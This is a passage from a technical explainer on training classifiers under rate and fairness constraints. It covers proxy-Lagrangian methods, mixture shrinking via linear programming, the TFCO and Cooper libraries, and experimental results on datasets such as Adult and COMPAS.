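This second result is limited because θ* has to meet the proxy constraints, which are stricter than the real ones. The ten-example classifier above meets the real 55% requirement but fails the hinge version, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a result as good as that classifier. If no model meets all the proxies, there is no θ* to compare with, and the theorem gives no bound on the objective. The finished classifier may still do better than any model that meets the proxies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

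The size of the allowed violation depends on how long training runs. When the θ-player solves its problem almost exactly in each round, the λ-player's swap regret is at most

ε_λ = 2B · √((m + 1) · ln(m + 1) / T),

where B is an upper limit on the size of its gradients. These gradients are just constraint values, so B is 1 if no constraint can miss its limit by more than 1 or have more than 1 to spare. With 10 constraints and 10,000 rounds, ε_λ is about 0.10, and the allowed violation is 0.10 divided by the average weight on the objective. If that weight is one half, a rate could miss its target by about 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a miss of at most one point at the same weight would take roughly four million rounds.

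The average weight on the objective could also be tiny, which would make both bounds useless. If some model meets every proxy constraint with a margin of γ to spare, the weight is at least (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ + B₀), where B₀ is the range of the objective. In the example with 10,000 rounds, γ would have to exceed 0.10 for this lower bound to be positive. These are worst-case figures, and training may do much better. An engineer can check whether a particular classifier is close to its targets by measuring its rates, but not from these bounds.

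### From thousands of models to a few

A mixture of 10,000 neural networks would be impractical to store and serve. Cotter and colleagues reduce it with a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. Training has already produced the models, so the program only has to choose a probability pₜ for each one:

minimize Σₜ pₜ · g₀(θₜ), subject to Σₜ pₜ · gᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε for every i, with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1.

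Here ε is the violation allowed for the full mixture. The full mixture satisfies these conditions, so the best solution has an objective at least as low. A linear program of this form always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero probabilities than it has constraints, not counting the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. The constraints here are the m limits and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, so at most m + 1 models remain, or 11 if m is 10.

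The cosine problem has one constraint, and its solution is a mixture of two candidates. Given the candidates 0, π/6 and π/2 and an ε of zero, the program would choose the even mixture of 0 and π/2 and discard π/6, the best single answer. The program uses only averages, so an engineer who needs a single model that meets every constraint has to select it another way.

### What the proofs cover and what engineers run

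The guarantee for non-convex models assumes an optimization oracle, a procedure that always finds parameters within a small error of the best possible for the current weights. Nobody has such a procedure for neural networks in general. A second version of the guarantee uses stochastic gradients, slopes estimated from small random batches of data, but requires a convex objective and convex proxies. A linear model trained with hinges meets both requirements. The original constraints can still be counts that change in jumps, because the θ-player never uses them.

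Engineers run the gradient version on neural networks, where neither proof applies. The θ-player takes one step in each round instead of solving its whole problem, and its regret is not guaranteed to be low. Shrinking still works, because it requires only a set of trained models and their measured losses and rates. If some mixture of these models is good, the linear program will find one.

Cotter and colleagues describe a simpler variant, "0-1 external," that replaces the table with ordinary multipliers. In each round, the θ-player takes a gradient step on the Lagrangian with proxy constraints, and the λ-player adds a multiple of each original constraint's value to that constraint's multiplier, keeping every multiplier at or above zero. (The algorithm's caption swaps the players' roles, but its pseudocode matches the description here.) The λ-player aims only for low external regret, which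 compares its record with that of a single setting of the multipliers kept for the whole run. The proof above needed a rule that moves only the weight on the objective, round by round, so it does not apply, and the variant has no guarantee even with an oracle. The variant is attractive because it adds very little to ordinary training code. Experiments are needed to show whether the more elaborate version is worth its extra complexity.

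### The software

Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019) is the open-source library behind Zaldivar's advice on fairness goals. A user writes a goal as a formula, such as recall ≥ 0.9, and the library builds both versions of the constraint. By default, the θ-player uses a hinge and the λ-player uses a true count. The library offers the proxy-Lagrangian, the simpler multiplier method and the shrinking procedure.

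Google Research's documentation includes an example with 1,000 simulated cases, 200 of them with wrong labels, and a recall target of 90%. Adding the constraint raised a linear model's recall from 80.2% to 89.98% and its average hinge loss from 0.613 to 0.684. Both the objective and the proxy are convex, so the example keeps the last model. Google Research recommends saving models during training and shrinking the set mainly when training oscillates or when a user wants the best possible performance from a model.

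Google last changed TFCO's code in July 2021, and Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, describe it as no longer actively maintained. They built their own library, Cooper, because machine learning researchers had moved from Google's TensorFlow framework to PyTorch. They took much of Cooper's design from TFCO. Cooper includes the proxy-Lagrangian and the damped multiplier updates that solved the cosine problem with a single answer.

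## What the 2019 experiments and later studies found

Cotter and colleagues tested their methods on seven classification datasets. Three are public, including the Adult census data that Goh and colleagues used in 2016, and four come from Google. The models were linear classifiers, neural networks and lattices, which store output values at points on a grid over the features and interpolate between them.

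For each dataset, the researchers compared unconstrained training with twelve constrained variants, which combine three optimization methods with four ways of choosing the final classifier. In the first method, both players use the hinge. In the other two, the simpler "0-1 external" method and the full proxy-Lagrangian with swap regret, only the θ-player uses a surrogate. The final classifier was a random mixture of all the saved models, the smaller mixture left after shrinking, the best single model, or the last one. The main measures were the error rate and the constraint violation, the amount by which the worst-satisfied constraint misses its limit. A negative violation means the classifier meets every constraint by a margin.

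### Two successes and two failures

On Filtering, one of the Google datasets, the production model was wrong on 39.72% of test examples. Unconstrained training cut that to 27.61%, but its constraint violation of 0.3227 was far too large for a replacement that had to meet the constraints. A mixture trained with swap regret had an error of 32.39% and a violation of 0.0130, which kept about 60% of the accuracy gain and removed 96% of the violation.

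On Map Intent, also from Google, constrained training lowered both test error and constraint violation. This can happen because unconstrained training minimizes a smooth loss on the training data, which doesn't guarantee the fewest mistakes on new data. Adding a constraint can lead to a model that generalizes better.

The method did worse on Business Entity Resolution, where the classifier decides whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The mixture's violation was 0 in training and 0.0898 in testing. On Adult, the mixture did not reduce the test violation, which was 0.0559 with the mixture and 0.0555 without constraints. The smallest group in Adult had only 345 positive training examples. A rate measured on 345 people has a standard error of up to 2.7 percentage points, and the test set is half as large, so a violation of five or six points could be largely noise.

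### Constraints that hold in training and fail on new data

A model can overfit its constraints as well as its labels. Training looks for parameters that keep each rate within its limit on one sample, and a flexible model can do this partly by exploiting chance patterns in that sample. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, proposed giving the two players different data. The θ-player fits the model on a training set, and the λ-player checks the constraints on a separate validation set, much as practitioners usually choose a model's settings on held-out data. The λ-player controls only one weight per constraint and one for the objective, so it has far less freedom to overfit than a neural network with thousands of parameters.

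The split also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the model. One version of the algorithm rounds the λ-player's weights to a finite grid, and an idealized optimizer picks one model for each grid point using the training set alone. With probability 1 − δ, the constraint values on new data then differ from those on the validation set by less than

B · √( [m · ln(10C/ε) + ln(2m/δ)] / 2n ),

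where m is the number of constraints, n the number of validation examples and ε the optimization tolerance. B is the range of a constraint's value on a single example, and C is an upper limit on the size of all the losses. With four constraints, 10,000 examples, B and C both equal to 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about four percentage points. It is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the data, each member counts 20 times as much toward the group's rate, so B is about 20 and the limit exceeds 80 points.

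As in the 2019 paper, the algorithms the researchers ran have no guarantee of their own. The researchers first tested them on a simulated problem designed to cause overfitting, with a recall target of 97%. Using separate data brought the classifiers closer to the target on the test set but slightly reduced accuracy. It helped most with the largest neural network.

They then used four real datasets and averaged the results over 100 runs. The baseline gave all the training data to both players, while the new method gave each player half. The table shows test error and, after the slash, constraint violation. All the constrained classifiers in the table are shrunken mixtures.

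| Dataset | No constraints | Swap regret, same data | Swap regret, separate data | External, same data | External, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2% / 0.300 | 17.3% / 0.022 | 19.9% / −0.008 | 18.1% / 0.001 | 19.5% / −0.012 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 15.6% / 0.278 | 22.2% / 0.073 | 22.1% / 0.072 | 23.2% / 0.042 | 26.7% / 0.041 |
| Adult | 15.6% / 0.075 | 15.6% / 0.011 | 16.9% / 0.005 | 15.6% / 0.013 | 16.5% / 0.008 |
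| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35.3% / 0.046 | 35.3% / 0.038 | 37.8% / 0.004 | 34.9% / 0.029 | 37.8% / 0.006 |

Using separate data clearly reduced the violation on three of the four datasets, but the error rate rose by between 0.9 and 2.9 percentage points. Part of that increase probably comes from fitting the model on half as many examples. The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose oversized neural networks for Adult and COMPAS to make overfitting visible.

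Results on the Adult dataset were much better in the 2018 experiments than in the 2019 ones. The 2018 constraint was the 80% rule, which uses rates calculated over every member of a group, not just the few hundred high earners, so the rates are less noisy.

Results on Business Entity Resolution hardly changed. Its constraints include a recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, and the test set has only 3,856 examples. If the countries are equally represented, half the examples are positive, and the classifier's true recall is exactly 95% everywhere, each country's measured recall has a standard error of about two points. Chance alone will then typically put the worst of the 16 three or four points below the target. Dividing the data differently can't remove this noise. An engineer would need more examples from each country, or a training target stricter than the real one.

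### Choosing an optimizer and a final model

The simulation described earlier strongly favored letting the λ-player count actual decisions instead of using the hinge. The evidence from the seven real datasets is less clear. Cotter and colleagues call their method's advantage inconclusive in one place and clear in another, and "inconclusive" is the safer reading. They also credit the external variant with a result on all seven datasets, but the training error on Thresholding, another Google dataset, is an exception.

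The swap-regret method has better theoretical support than the simpler external method, but the 2018 results show no practical benefit from it. When both players used the same data, the external method had the lower test violation on three of the four datasets. Its error was higher on two of the four, lower on one and equal on Adult. An engineer adding constraints to existing training code could reasonably start with ordinary multipliers and true counts.

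The linear program that shrinks the mixture can put all the probability on one model, so its solution is at least as good on the training data as any saved model that meets the same limits. That advantage can disappear on new data, as the result for Business Entity Resolution suggests. Cotter and colleagues recommend the last model for practical use, although the best single model did better in their experiments. The last model is more convenient because it needs no saved copies or selection step, but if training oscillates, its quality depends on when training stops.

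### Random classifiers in practice

A random mixture can be hard to defend to the people it affects. Two identical loan applicants may get different answers, and a rejected applicant may succeed by applying again. Engineers also find it harder to reproduce a mistake, and they have to store and maintain several models. Shrinking the mixture reduces the number of models, but the choice among them is still random.

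In 2019, Harikrishna Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta studied how to turn randomized classifiers into deterministic ones. One approach replaces the random draw with a number computed from the example's own features. The same application then always goes to the same model, while the overall rates stay close to those of the mixture. This handles repeated applications better than unequal treatment, because two applicants who differ in some trivial detail can still get different models.

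Another approach is to change the training so that a single model is enough. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, used an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term for each constraint. If g is the constraint's value, λ its multiplier and α a positive weight, the constraint contributes

λg + αg² when g ≥ −λ/(2α), and −λ²/(4α) otherwise.

The cosine problem from the previous section shows why this helps. The ordinary Lagrangian never has its lowest point at the right answer, π/6. With α = 4 and λ = 0.577, the squared term bends the curve upward around π/6, so that π/6 becomes the lowest point. The first player can then stay there without a mixture.

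Boero and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this removes the gap between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version even when the problem is not convex. The conditions include continuous loss functions, so the proof does not cover true prediction rates. Their experiment used the COMPAS data and limited how much the predicted probabilities could change when they altered someone's gender or race. The multipliers oscillated much less than with the ordinary Lagrangian. The last model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary method's last model and met the constraints better. The share of predictions that changed with gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%.

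A random mixture of the ordinary method's models did about as well as the augmented method's single model. The objection to the mixture was that it requires storing and deploying several models. Boero and colleagues did not test the proxy-Lagrangian or the shrinking procedure, which reduces the number of models in the mixture.

### Comparisons with later methods

Cotter himself helped develop a competitor. Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021), in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*, started from the fact that an engineer can usually meet a single rate target by moving the classifier's threshold. If the target is a false positive rate of 1%, every setting of the model's parameters θ has a threshold t that achieves it. Their method treats t as a function of θ. With g as a smooth version of the constraint, the threshold has to move at the rate

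dt/dθ = −(∂g/∂θ) / (∂g/∂t)

to keep the constraint satisfied as θ changes. Training includes this movement when it calculates how a change in θ affects the objective, so it needs no multipliers. Every so often, the algorithm resets the threshold using true counts. Like the 2019 method, it uses surrogates only where it needs slopes.

Kumar and colleagues compared this method with Google's TFCO library on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The classifiers had to detect attributes such as black hair or a smile at a fixed false positive rate, while missing as few positives as possible. At a false positive rate of 1%, the average share of positives missed across six attributes was 50.3% with ordinary training, 47.9% with TFCO and 44.6% with the new method. At 10%, the averages were 14.3%, 12.5% and 11.7%. The new method beat TFCO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and its lead was largest at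 the lowest false positive rate.

TFCO performed worse when it had to handle ten false positive targets at once. Kumar and colleagues measured the average true positive rate over several ranges of false positive rates, rescaled to a maximum of 100. For the range up to 20%, TFCO averaged 82.4 across eight attributes, compared with 84.9 for ordinary training and 86.8 for the new method. TFCO also did worse than ordinary training for the ranges up to 5% and 10%, but better for the two narrowest ranges.

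This is a direct test of Google's software, but not necessarily of the proxy-Lagrangian, because TFCO also offers the simpler multiplier method and the main text of the 2021 paper doesn't name the optimizer used. The new method covers fewer problems. It needs a threshold for each constraint it must meet exactly, so it suits a single false positive target or a separate threshold for each group. One shared threshold can't generally meet a recall target, a churn limit and several fairness goals together, which is the kind of problem the Google papers address.

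Two more recent studies tested neither the proxy-Lagrangian nor TFCO. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared four algorithms on US census data, two based on the augmented Lagrangian. They limited the difference between groups' average losses because, unlike prediction rates, losses change smoothly. In the main experiment, they predicted whether Oklahoma residents earned more than $50,000 and compared white and non-white people. They judged the augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. On test data, the smoothed version reduced the average distance of the two groups' positive prediction rates from their mean from 0.098 to 0.083, but raised the error rate from 20.9% to 22.3%.

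Another result from the benchmark supports Cotter and colleagues' case for checking the original constraints. The switching subgradient method, which optimizes the objective when the constraints hold and otherwise updates the model to reduce their violation, satisfied the limit on losses better than any other algorithm. But its positive prediction rates were no more equal across groups than those of the unconstrained model, with an average distance of 0.103. A classifier can equalize the groups' losses and still approve them at different rates, so someone who needs similar approval rates has to constrain or at least measure them.

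Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, built the constraint into the network. Their "fairness layer" replaces the raw outputs for a batch of people with the closest set of outputs that satisfies the constraint. The layer is also active during training, so the rest of the network learns to work with the adjustment. When detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, one network reached 91.8% accuracy with the layer, 88.8% when the researchers adjusted its outputs only after training, and 50.1%, little better than guessing, when they used a penalty in the loss.

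That last figure does not measure the 2019 method. Troxell and colleagues list the method under "Lagrangian penalty" in a survey of earlier work, but the penalties they tested had fixed weights. Their baselines included neither the proxy-Lagrangian nor ordinary multipliers that adjust during training. Fixed weights large enough to satisfy very tight limits can overwhelm the main objective.

The layer's guarantee also covers only groups' average outputs. Equal averages do not guarantee equal rates of positive decisions, as the 2016 comparison with average scores showed. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that constraining actual decisions would make their optimization problem non-convex and impractical for many applications. The layer also needs to know each person's group whenever it makes predictions, while a classifier trained with rate constraints needs that information only during training,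 unless group membership is one of its features. This difference matters where privacy rules allow a company to collect group data for a study but not to use it in individual decisions.
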